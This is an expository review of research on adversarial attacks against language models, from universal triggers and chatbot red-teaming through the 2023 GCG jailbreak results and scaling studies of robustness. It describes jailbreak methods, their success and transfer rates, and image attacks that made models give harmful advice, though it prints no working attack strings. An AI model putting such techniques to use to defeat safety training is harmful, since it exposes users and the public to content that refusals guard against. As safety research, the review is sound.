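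The goal was still to flip the classifier's label, but the attacker had no original text to stay close to. This closely resembles an attack on a chat model's guard classifier. A reader in 2019 could have expected such filters to improve against familiar attacks and to fail again when attackers found a new way to vary their text.

Some of the same researchers then tested chatbots instead of the filter. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had workers hold 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and try to provoke offensive replies. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. The chatbots wrote about half of all messages, so roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

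Many workers got these replies by being offensive first. In more than 42% of the conversations, the human sent at least three unsafe messages or probing questions. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copied their input and tended to agree with the other speaker, so a worker could send abusive messages until the chatbot produced abuse too.

### One trigger for many inputs

TextFooler has to search again for every text it attacks. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a single short string that would make a model fail on almost any input. Write a for the trigger, t for a text and f(a; t) for the model's output when the trigger precedes the text. If the attacker wants the label ỹ, the aim is to find the trigger

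a* = arg min E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))].

L is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the output approaches ỹ, and E is its average over many texts. The search needs access to the model's internals (white-box access), but anyone can reuse the finished trigger without it.

Adding three unrelated words to the start of film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In textual entailment, adding the word "nobody" before the second sentence reduced accuracy on true entailments from about 90% to below 1% in all three models tested, including one that the researchers had not used to find the word.

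Wallace and colleagues traced that result to the training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the answer "contradiction", a shortcut all three models had learned. Triggers transferred less reliably in reading comprehension, where they had to make a model give an answer the attacker chose. One trigger for "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on the model it was built for and between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time on three others. They suggested that an attacker could plant such text on a web page for a search engine or home assistant to read. Chat models that read other people's web pages and emails now face the same threat.

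The experiment closest to a jailbreak used GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. The researchers wrote thirty racist statements as targets and used them to search for a six-token trigger that made racist continuations more likely. The trigger they found was nonsense to a human reader. They examined 100 continuations from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and judged 98% of them racial or offensive and 63% explicitly racist. With only the trigger's one word for an ethnic group, 2% were explicitly racist, so the subject alone did not account for the effect.

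The same trigger made a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters produce explicit racism 58% of the time. It was therefore reasonable to expect people to share strings that worked on many requests and several models, as happened with an attack on chat models in 2023. But the evidence for transfer was narrow, because the two versions of GPT-2 share a design and training data. The explanation based on "nobody" also didn't extend to GPT-2, whose nonsensical trigger had no comparable explanation.

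Wallace and colleagues also settled for a looser goal than most jailbreakers have. They considered it impossible to make GPT-2 produce one specific text regardless of what the user had written, because a strong language model continues the user's text grammatically, so they aimed for any text with similar content. A racist rant can take many forms and, unlike a set of instructions, doesn't have to be accurate.

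### Harmful text from harmless prompts

Language models may produce harmful text even without an attacker. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and gave the first halves to five language models as prompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The researchers scored prompts and continuations with Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

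| Model | Parameters | After non-toxic prompts (%) | After toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 60 | 90 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 48 | 88 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 50 | 87 |
| CTRL, web style | 1.63 billion | 50 | 85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 1.63 billion | 44 | 82 |

These rates look alarming partly because each model had 25 chances to produce a toxic continuation. If all prompts were equally risky, a model that did so 2.7% of the time would reach 50%. At that rate, a product with millions of users would still produce a great many toxic replies.

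The "non-toxic" prompts were also less ordinary than that label suggests. Gehman and colleagues drew half their sentences from those that Perspective scored as toxic, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic by themselves. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be the beginnings of toxic sentences. Some break off just after an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", where an insult is a likely continuation. The paper shows that a harmless-looking prompt can lead to abuse, but its percentages don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. *GLaM* (2021) reports that a later large model's continuations also became more toxic as the prompts did.

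Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, deliberately searched for harmless prompts of this kind, testing a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They used a second copy of Gopher to write questions and a smaller classifier, trained on Xu and colleagues' conversations, to label the replies. This is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before users do. The team wanted well-formed questions that real users might ask, and criticised earlier adversarial examples for being arbitrary or unintelligible.

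The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions mostly exploited one weakness: 78% contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A less aggressive version wrote questions about as varied and effective as those written by Xu and colleagues' paid workers.

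People and programs found different faults. Of the workers' opening questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions Gopher wrote before any further training. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in the workers' conversations. Dinan and colleagues' workers had already found failures that automated word swaps miss, and by 2022 a program that could write freely was finding failures that people missed. The chatbot also became more likely to give offensive replies as an adversarial conversation went on, so testing it only on single messages would have underestimated the risk.

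### Size made little difference

These studies are better evidence than the attacks on classifiers that size alone does not make a model more robust. GPT-3 is about 1,400 times the size of the small version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tested, yet the two had almost the same rates of toxic output. In a closer comparison, between the small and medium versions of GPT-2, both produced toxic text at least once 47% of the time after non-toxic prompts. With no prompt, the medium version did so 45% of the time and the small version 33%. The researchers concluded that size had only a minor effect.

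The trigger results fit this. The drop from 63% to 58% between the two versions of GPT-2 could be chance, since the first figure comes from 100 continuations. The search also targeted the smaller model, so a trigger built for the larger model might have worked better on that model. The other studies add little evidence, because Dinan and colleagues didn't vary the size of their classifier and Perez and colleagues attacked a single large chatbot.

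The T5 classifiers, by contrast, became much harder to fool with synonyms as they grew. One likely reason is that a larger classifier gets better at labeling text correctly, which is what its developers want, while a larger language model gets better at predicting its training text, including the offensive parts. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, and pointed out that OpenAI had designed GPT-3's data to be similar. If the training data caused the toxic output, there was no reason to expect that adding parameters would remove it.

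### Warnings made before ChatGPT

Several of these researchers said that people would attack deployed systems. Dinan and colleagues wrote that any automatic detector of abuse "can be expected to be adversarially attacked". Wallace and colleagues warned that attackers could distribute triggers widely, "for anyone to fool machine learning models". Xu and colleagues, looking back at Tay, wrote that "any model deployed to face users has to be robust to adversarial attacks".

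These warnings were right, and more specific than most of the literature on synonym swapping, but they partly described the past, since users had already attacked Tay. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey of research priorities, closes by recommending that the field build a research community that can identify "potential future hazards" and adapt as new problems emerge. That advice is good preparation for unexpected hazards, but it doesn't predict a particular one. None of these warnings describes a user persuading a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

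### Models with no refusals to defeat

A serious objection to treating these results as early jailbreaking is that nobody had trained GPT-2, the GPT-3 that Gehman and colleagues tested, or Gopher to refuse anything. Gopher behaved like a chatbot only because the researchers placed a written description of one before each conversation. When these models produced abuse, they were continuing text as pretraining had taught them to. A reader could have concluded that models should be taught to refuse, and Perez and colleagues did recommend adding examples in which a speaker refuses to answer certain questions.

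The objection is right about the headline numbers, because a toxic reply from a model without refusal training is weak evidence of how well such training will work. It applies less to experiments in which researchers had already tried to make a model safer. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot to change the subject after an offensive message, a crude precursor to refusal. They thought that a model wouldn't know how to respond to hostile users if abuse were simply removed from its training data. They reported that their chatbot was safer than existing ones and just as engaging, which was a reason for optimism.

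Gehman and colleagues' attempts to make GPT-2 less toxic only partly worked. Further training on non-toxic text cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic output from 48% to 23%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so from 88% to 59%. Blocking a list of offensive words barely helped. The lowest rates, 17% and 49%, came from a method that steers the model as it writes, but the researchers gave it only 10 attempts per prompt instead of 25, which makes it look better than it was. Nobody had searched for prompts that would defeat these defences, so a determined attacker could probably have produced toxic output more often.

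These results led Gehman and colleagues to ask whether further training can ever make a language model fully "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data. That question is the best reason to call their work a forerunner of jailbreak research. If later training suppresses what a model has learned without removing it, some prompt may still bring it out, in a chat model as much as in GPT-2. The research on synonym swaps didn't raise this question, because a sentiment classifier has no learned behavior that later training is meant to suppress.

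Most of these studies also measured offensiveness, while jailbreakers often want information. Perez and colleagues came closer to testing for jailbreaks when they looked for leaks of personal data. A leaked phone number, like a dangerous recipe, does harm because it is correct. They asked their chatbot for a phone number in 100,000 different ways and received 2,790 distinct numbers. Of these, 479 were in its training data, including real people's mobile numbers.

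Toxicity scores also cannot be used to count jailbreaks once a model has learned to refuse. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. A program built to provoke toxic replies asked the model how to tell whether a cat was a good friend. The model politely replied that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the automatic classifier gave this reply a 0.987 probability of being toxic.

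Researchers had to attack models with refusal training to find out how much protection it gave. Anthropic did this shortly before ChatGPT appeared, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and found that larger models trained with human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones.

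## The 2023 test in which older attack algorithms failed on chat models

People wrote the attacks in Anthropic's tests by hand, but in June 2023 Carlini and colleagues used attack programs. They ran two existing programs against a chat model with safety training, and the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time. They suspected that the programs were too weak to show whether safety training worked or whether chat models shared the fragility of BERT-style classifiers, and they found a way to test that suspicion.

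### Two attacks built for other jobs

The first program, GBDA, came from research on label flipping. An attack on an image classifier can use gradients, which show how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. Words do not allow tiny changes. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, got round this by letting each position in a text hold a mixture of words, such as 70% "film" and 30% "movie". The program adjusts the mixtures gradually and only then picks actual words. For an original text x and an edited one x′, it tries to minimise

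ℓ(x′) + λ₁N(x′) + λ₂ρ(x, x′).

The term ℓ falls to zero once the classifier is wrong by a set margin, N measures how unnatural the new text is, ρ measures how much its meaning has changed, and the two λs weight these penalties. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews. It did about as well against classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the labels of 92% to 97% of the texts they had classified correctly in four datasets.

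The second program, ARCA, had a different purpose. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to help developers find bad behaviour before releasing a model. Write f(x) for a model's most likely continuation of the prompt x. ARCA looks for a prompt x and an output o such that

f(x) = o and φ(x, o) is high,

where φ scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor is worried about, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation. The program changes one token at a time and keeps the change that scores best.

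ARCA dates from March 2023, so it is not one of the older attacks, but it extends the approach behind the trigger phrases of Wallace and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues considered ARCA stronger than its predecessors, so they did not test those separately.

### Making a polite model swear

Each trial started from a harmless conversation between a person and an assistant. The program could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. Carlini and colleagues counted the attack as a success if a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

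The chat format made the attack harder than the task Jones and colleagues had set. Their program controlled the text up to the point where the model began writing. In a chat, the application adds a marker after the user's message to start the assistant's turn, and the attacker cannot change the marker.

The three targets were GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. LLaMA is a Meta model with no safety training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that other researchers trained further, partly to avoid toxic replies. The table gives success rates in percent.

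| Model | Safety training | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after question | GBDA, tokens before question | GBDA, tokens after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | No | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The paper describes both attacks as largely ineffective, which is true of the results on Vicuna but not of ARCA's results on GPT-2. Even the 8% success rate on Vicuna may be too high, because in a few cases a model produced the phrase and then took it back, as when Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

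ARCA's results with the added tokens before the question undermine the case for safety training, which rests on the drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna. With the tokens in that position, ARCA succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 6% on Vicuna. Safety training can't explain the low rate on LLaMA. ARCA's weakness at controlling a model's output from a distance can explain it, and could also have protected Vicuna in both token positions.

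GBDA succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-2 used as a classifier, even though it had to preserve the meaning of the text. Against GPT-2 used to write text, it could add any tokens but succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time. The two teams may have used different sizes of GPT-2, but the gap is large. Having to produce an exact phrase instead of any wrong label hurt GBDA far more than the freedom to add any tokens helped it.

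### Tasks with a known solution

An attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the program missed an input that would break the model. Weak attacks had often made defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed testing the attack first. They replaced the last layer of a defended classifier with one guaranteed to give a different answer somewhere within the allowed distance of each test image. Then they reran the designers' original attack on the modified classifier. If the attack could not find this error, its failure on the original classifier was weak evidence that the classifier was robust. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann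 and colleagues broke the other two.

Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, and in 2023 their team built a version for language models. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia and put up to a million different openings in front of each one to see how GPT-2 would continue. After the word "Barack", the model nearly always writes "Obama". But if the opening has set up a bracket just before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The team looked for rare continuations of this kind, ones with a probability of about one in a million. Write p for the fixed piece of text, q for the rare continuation and s for the opening. The task was to find any s for which

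Gen(s ‖ p) = q,

where Gen is the model's continuation and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The brute-force search had already found one such opening, so every task had a solution and a perfect attack would score 100%.

The team first gave ARCA and GBDA as many tokens as the known solution used, then up to ten times as many.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA (% of tasks solved) | GBDA (% of tasks solved) |
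|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times | 30.6 | 9.5 |

ARCA missed more than two-thirds of the solutions on GPT-2, even with ten times the tokens, and GPT-2 was the model on which it had looked most effective. ARCA is therefore too unreliable for its failure on Vicuna to show that Vicuna is safe.

Three months earlier, Jones and colleagues had already found that GBDA was poor at this kind of task, even on a model with no safety training. When they tried to make GPT-2 produce specific toxic phrases of three tokens, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and GBDA 4%. ARCA's 58% looks much better than its 11.1% on the brute-force tasks, but Jones and colleagues could calculate success rates only for phrases that at least one of their programs had managed to produce, which were probably the easier ones.

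The brute-force test was limited to GPT-2, because running the search on larger models would have taken too much computation, and its target continuations were not toxic. It also can't be used to correct the earlier figures. Dividing Vicuna's 8% by ARCA's 30.6% would not give Vicuna's true failure rate, because the tasks were different. The test showed that the attacks often miss solutions, but not that any solutions existed for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues turned to images to show that.

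### Images that controlled the reply

Carlini and colleagues attacked open chat models that accept images as well as text. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. They tested LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, one of them trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The attack worked 100% of the time on all four.

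The changes to the images were small, and attacks on LLaVA required the smallest. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes it reports differ by a factor of only about three to five.

The models also gave harmful replies to requests they had otherwise handled safely. One model refused to explain how to get away with murder, but offered advice when the prompt included an adversarial image. Carlini and colleagues thought the advice was poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability. The attack would not count as a success under a stricter standard that required the answer to help an attacker.

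These results matter for text because a model that accepts images processes words and pictures together, as vectors of the same kind. The language model converts each token into a vector, and a separate program converts the picture. According to the paper, Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model, and its developers left Vicuna's parameters unchanged when they connected it to the image program. So a chat model that had resisted at least 92% of the text attacks produced toxic replies every time the attacker could choose the vectors more freely, which means its safety training had not removed its ability to produce them.

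Text might not be able to produce the harmful replies that images did, because each token has one fixed vector, while an image can produce vectors that match no token. Even a small colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values to adjust, compared with 30 tokens of text. But with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^134 ways to fill those 30 places, and the attacks had tried almost none of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that a better search over text would also make safety-trained models produce harmful output. The image results made it plausible that the models could give harmful replies, and the GPT-2 tasks explained why existing attacks might have missed the text that led to them.

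### The conjecture confirmed

The following month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture with an improved automatic search. It reported success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Carlini and Milad Nasr also co-wrote this paper.

Zou and colleagues call the improved search a simple extension of AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020. They also ran AutoPrompt and GBDA on two open chat models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In one test, an attack succeeded if it made the model output an exact harmful text. In the other, the user's message made a harmful request, and an attack succeeded if it got the model to attempt an answer. The table gives success rates in percent for 100 targets of each kind.

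| Method | Exact text, Vicuna | Exact text, Llama 2 Chat | Harmful request, Vicuna | Harmful request, Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (2021) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| Improved search (2023) | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |

The older methods seem to have failed in June partly because of the task they were given, and not only because they searched badly. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, had a 95% success rate against Vicuna in the July test. The June test required an attack to make a model swear in the middle of a harmless conversation. The July test used requests that were already harmful, so the attack only had to reverse the model's decision to refuse, which is much closer to flipping a classifier's label.

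This comparison makes AutoPrompt look a little better than it should, since Zou and colleagues ran it with their own goal and much of the rest of their procedure. AutoPrompt also did much worse than the improved search when the task was to produce an exact text. Neither study tested ARCA with the easier goal. ARCA had outperformed AutoPrompt in Jones and colleagues' tests, and with that goal it might well have scored higher than 8% on Vicuna.

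A reader of the literature up to 2021 could therefore have correctly predicted that some inputs would break chat models, and that a program that adjusts tokens using the model's internals could find some of them. The same reader could not have predicted the success rates. GBDA had set records for flipping labels, but it came last in this test, with a success rate of at most 4%. Nothing in its results on BERT or on classifiers built from GPT-2 suggested this.

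Zou and colleagues suggest that such a simple attack had not appeared sooner because earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling classifiers, where the main difficulty was keeping the text close to the original. Fooling a classifier with meaningless text proves little, so few people tried to improve attacks that produced it. Guo and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that trigger phrases often contain unnatural combinations of words that a person would easily spot. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Wallace and colleagues had already used a meaningless trigger to make GPT-2 produce racist text in 2019. There was not yet a widely used chat model whose refusals made the idea worth pursuing.

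### How far the attacks transferred

Zou and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so they searched for strings of text that worked on open models, mainly Vicuna, and then tried the same strings on the commercial ones. The paper's headline success rate of "up to 84%" covers both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the rates for the two models were very different. The detailed results below are for 388 harmful requests.

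| Model | Request alone (%) | Best single short string (%) | At least one of several strings worked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column gives the attacker several tries at each request. This is realistic, since a real attacker can keep trying, but it makes any single string look more effective than it was. PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail, because the researchers checked eight of its replies to each prompt. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. On any of these counts, the attack worked about half the time on GPT-4 and nearly always on GPT-3.5.

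Earlier results gave reason to expect some transfer between models. Wallace and colleagues' trigger had worked on two sizes of GPT-2. Jones and colleagues gave the much larger GPT-3 100 short prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases, and it produced toxic text for 20 of them. The surprise in 2023 was that a string found on one company's model could work on another company's model.

The high rate for GPT-3.5 may be due in good part to Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT, which made Vicuna partly a copy of the model under attack. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer easily from a copy to its source. Zou and colleagues raised this possibility and warned that the lower rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 might not mean that newer models were more robust. They also thought that a filter in front of Claude 2's chat interface might have blocked some attempts.

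Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models. They used the same search method and the same groups of source models, but measured the gain, which is the success rate with the added string minus the rate without it. They confirmed that strings transferred to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Results were inconsistent among the open models. The average gain was zero on Google's Gemma-7B, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and one version of Starling. Strings built for one size of Llama 2 Chat did not work reliably on the other.

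The models that resisted had been safety-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues made one of these by training a plain Llama 2 partly on replies from Llama 2 Chat. On five sets of unsafe requests with no attack, it gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama 2 Chat, so the two would have seemed almost equally safe in ordinary testing. But Meade and colleagues found that imitation models as a group were highly vulnerable once a program searched for attack strings.

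Vicuna, the only safety-trained model in the June 2023 text test, is also an imitation model. It therefore belonged to the more fragile group, but it still looked robust.

Even when Meade and colleagues aimed the search directly at the well-defended 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, it raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 84% to 88% on the smaller version for attack strings meant to work on many requests. The two papers used different requests and judged replies differently. Zou and colleagues' automatic check looked for particular strings in the reply. Meade and colleagues considered this unreliable and used a separate model to decide whether each reply was harmful. Results also varied a lot between runs of the search, so a high rate from a few successful runs and a low average over many can both be accurate.

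Meade and colleagues claim only that this method seldom finds strings that work across models, not that the resistant models have no weak points. Their caution is right for the same reason it was right to doubt ARCA's results on Vicuna. Their study covers models released by early 2024, and its rates should not be applied to later ones.

### Whether hand-written jailbreaks had already settled the question

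Users had been jailbreaking ChatGPT by hand for months before June 2023, for instance by claiming to be researchers who needed examples of harmful text, so nobody needed a program just to show that chat models could be broken. One working jailbreak proves that a model can fail, however many automatic attacks fail against it. Vicuna's 8% therefore did not show that safety training had solved the problem.

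Carlini and colleagues knew about these jailbreaks and described them as anecdotes that were hard to study scientifically. In a talk on the same research, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) raised the objection that all this had been done already and said two things were missing, "the science" and "the adversary". He was presumably referring to the hand-written jailbreaks.

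The complaint about science is fair, because a screenshot of a successful jailbreak doesn't show how many attempts failed. A collection of screenshots therefore can't show whether one model is safer than another or whether a new training method helps. A developer can also train a model to refuse one well-known prompt without making it any harder to break with a new one. Attack programs can run the same search on every model and report a success rate, but the June result shows that this rate can be very misleading when the search is poor.

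The complaint about the adversary is weaker, because people were capable adversaries. When the program's strings, which no person would have thought of, failed on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had one author reword the failed requests, with a limit of 30 seconds each. Simple rewording worked on nearly all of them.

Hand-written jailbreaks also did not show whether the older research had identified the right weakness. Posing as a researcher works by persuasion, which the work on synonym swaps and trigger phrases had not studied. The strings found by Zou and colleagues, by contrast, mostly make little sense to a reader, and the method that produced them comes directly from the earlier attacks on classifiers and GPT-2. The older work had described both the weakness behind this kind of jailbreak and a way to exploit it.

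## One study of classifiers and chat models at many sizes

The improved search that Zou and colleagues ran against chat models in 2023 also works against classifiers, so researchers can attack both kinds of model in the same way and compare the results. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger classifiers were usually harder to attack, but on some tasks size made no difference or larger models were easier to attack. Chat models with safety training became steadily harder to attack as their size increased.

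The team had released two earlier versions in 2024, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* in July and *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* later that year. Some findings changed between versions, which gives a partial check on their reliability.

### Six classification tasks and one refusal task

The models in the AdvGLUE table differed in design and pretraining as well as size. Howe and colleagues avoided those other differences by using Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and were trained the same way on the same 300 billion tokens. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with a part that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

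The team trained these classifiers on six tasks. In the two standard tasks, the model judges whether a film review is positive (IMDB) or whether an email is spam (Spam). In Helpful and Harmless, it compares two conversations with an assistant and picks the one in which the assistant behaved better. The last two tasks use examples generated by a program, and the model judges whether two passwords are the same (PasswordMatch) or which of two words is longer (WordLength). Before any attack, every model scored below 75% on Helpful and Harmless and above 85% on the other four tasks.

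For the refusal task, the researchers gave chat models harmful requests from a public test set called StrongREJECT, such as a request for help with a fake insurance claim on a Rolls-Royce. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the model refused the plain request but did not refuse after the attack. Because the test measures whether the model refuses, not whether its answer is useful, the attack success rate is reasonably comparable to the rate for a classifier.

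The study used three attacks. The strongest is GCG, the search from Zou and colleagues' paper. BEAST is faster but weaker, and RandomToken is a baseline that tries random text. In the main tests, each attack could only add a short meaningless string to the end of the prompt, 10 tokens long for GCG and RandomToken and 25 for BEAST. This gives the attacker far less freedom than a jailbreaker has.

The restriction makes the results easier to trust, because a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam. Synonym swaps are riskier, and Howe and colleagues criticise the earlier study of T5 models because its edits sometimes damaged a text enough to make the right label unclear. Such edits make the exact T5 figures less reliable, but they probably don't explain why the larger models did better. The attack had to replace more words to fool the larger T5 models, so invalid edits were probably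 more common with those models and would have made them look weaker than they were.

### Classifiers without safety training

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

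In a talk about the study, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), co-author Adam Gleave summed up the results for these models as "a mess". He said that attack success on Spam fell from about 90% to about 10% over the full range of sizes, but that this took roughly a thousandfold increase in parameters.

These figures also depend on how strong an attack the researchers chose. They ran GCG for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for two on the other three tasks, because success rates approached 100% with longer attacks. The largest IMDB classifier's rate of under 20% was therefore measured against a deliberately short attack. The older claim that models stay breakable in the worst case held for every classifier size tested.

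To separate the effect of size from the choice of attack strength, Howe and colleagues measured how quickly success rises as the attacker spends more computing power, or compute. Write ρ for the success rate and κ for the attacker's compute. The relation was close to

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b.

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and doubling the compute multiplies those odds by 2ᵃ. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, doubling its compute raises that to about 18% when a is 1 and about 14% when a is 0.5. A smaller a is therefore better for the defender. The table gives the results for GCG.

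| Task | Were larger classifiers harder to attack? | Did extra compute help the attacker less against them? |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yes | Yes |
| Spam | Overall, with reversals | Yes |
| Helpful | Generally | Yes |
| Harmless | Generally | Yes |
| PasswordMatch | Generally | No clear effect |
| WordLength | No | No clear effect |

Each step of an attack also takes more compute against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to test each change. The same number of steps takes about 1,500 times as much compute against the largest Pythia classifier as against the smallest. On four of the six tasks, larger size also made extra steps less productive.

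The second advantage depended on the attack. When the researchers used BEAST on Spam, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models than against smaller ones, in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

### How much chance matters

Training the same model twice can produce very different robustness. In the July 2024 version, the team trained classifiers from several copies of each Pythia model, saved during the last 10% of pretraining, and varied the random starting values of the part added to assign labels. Both changes affected robustness considerably, but the choice of saved copy mattered more. The variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold change in model size.

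*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a FAR.AI post about the research, offers an explanation. FAR.AI is the AI safety nonprofit where most of the team worked. According to the post, training can arrive at many solutions that classify ordinary text about equally well. Only some of them also resist attacks, and ordinary training doesn't favour those, so whether a model of any size ends up with one depends largely on luck.

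This is a problem for any study that tests only one model of each size. Each T5 model was about four times as large as the one before it, so luck could explain the difference between two adjacent models. Luck is less likely to explain the whole drop in attack success, which came over a 180-fold increase in parameters. The BERT comparisons are more vulnerable to chance, because BERT-base and BERT-large are much closer in size than the smallest and largest T5 models. Chance may also help explain why GLUE scores predicted AdvGLUE scores poorly.

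### Chat models that had learned to refuse

The larger the Qwen2.5 chat model, the less often attacks overcame its refusals on StrongREJECT, with none of the reversals seen on Spam.

Howe and colleagues suggest that safety training explains the contrast. They think larger models learn more from each safety-training example, so the same training protects a large model better than a small one. The Pythia classifiers had no such training, which would explain why size helped them so unevenly. If this is right, the older claim that size alone does not solve the problem was correct, but people usually interpreted it too pessimistically for models that also had safety training.

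The best support for this explanation comes from the team's adversarial training experiments, in which larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. But a model can need fewer examples because it was more robust before the training. If one model starts with an attack success rate of 80% and another with 40%, and each round of training halves the rate for either model, the first takes three rounds to reach 10% and the second takes two.

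The three versions of the study disagree on whether larger models gain more from adversarial training. The July version reports that they "respond substantially better" to it. The second version reports that the training narrows the gap between large and small models. In the published version, models of all sizes benefit proportionally, and the larger ones keep their lead without increasing it. Part of the disagreement may come from how one measures the gap. In the example above, the two models are 40 percentage points apart at the start and only 5 points apart after three rounds, but one rate is always twice the other.

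The published finding counts most against the proposed explanation because it comes from the widest range of model sizes. However, the paper's conclusion describes adversarial training as increasingly effective on larger models, which is hard to reconcile with proportional benefits.

Differences between the chat models before the attack are another possible explanation. Without an attack, the models refused between 55.6% and 98.1% of harmful requests, and larger models generally refused more. Small models may be worse at recognising harmful requests, and a refusal that was only slightly more likely than an answer is probably easy to reverse.

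The attack success rate leaves out the requests that a model answers without an attack, so it can also understate how much safer the best model is. Suppose an attack overcame half the refusals of a model that initially refused 55.6% of harmful requests, and half those of one that refused 98.1%. The attack success rate would be 50% for both, but the first model would answer about 72 of 100 harmful requests and the second about 51.

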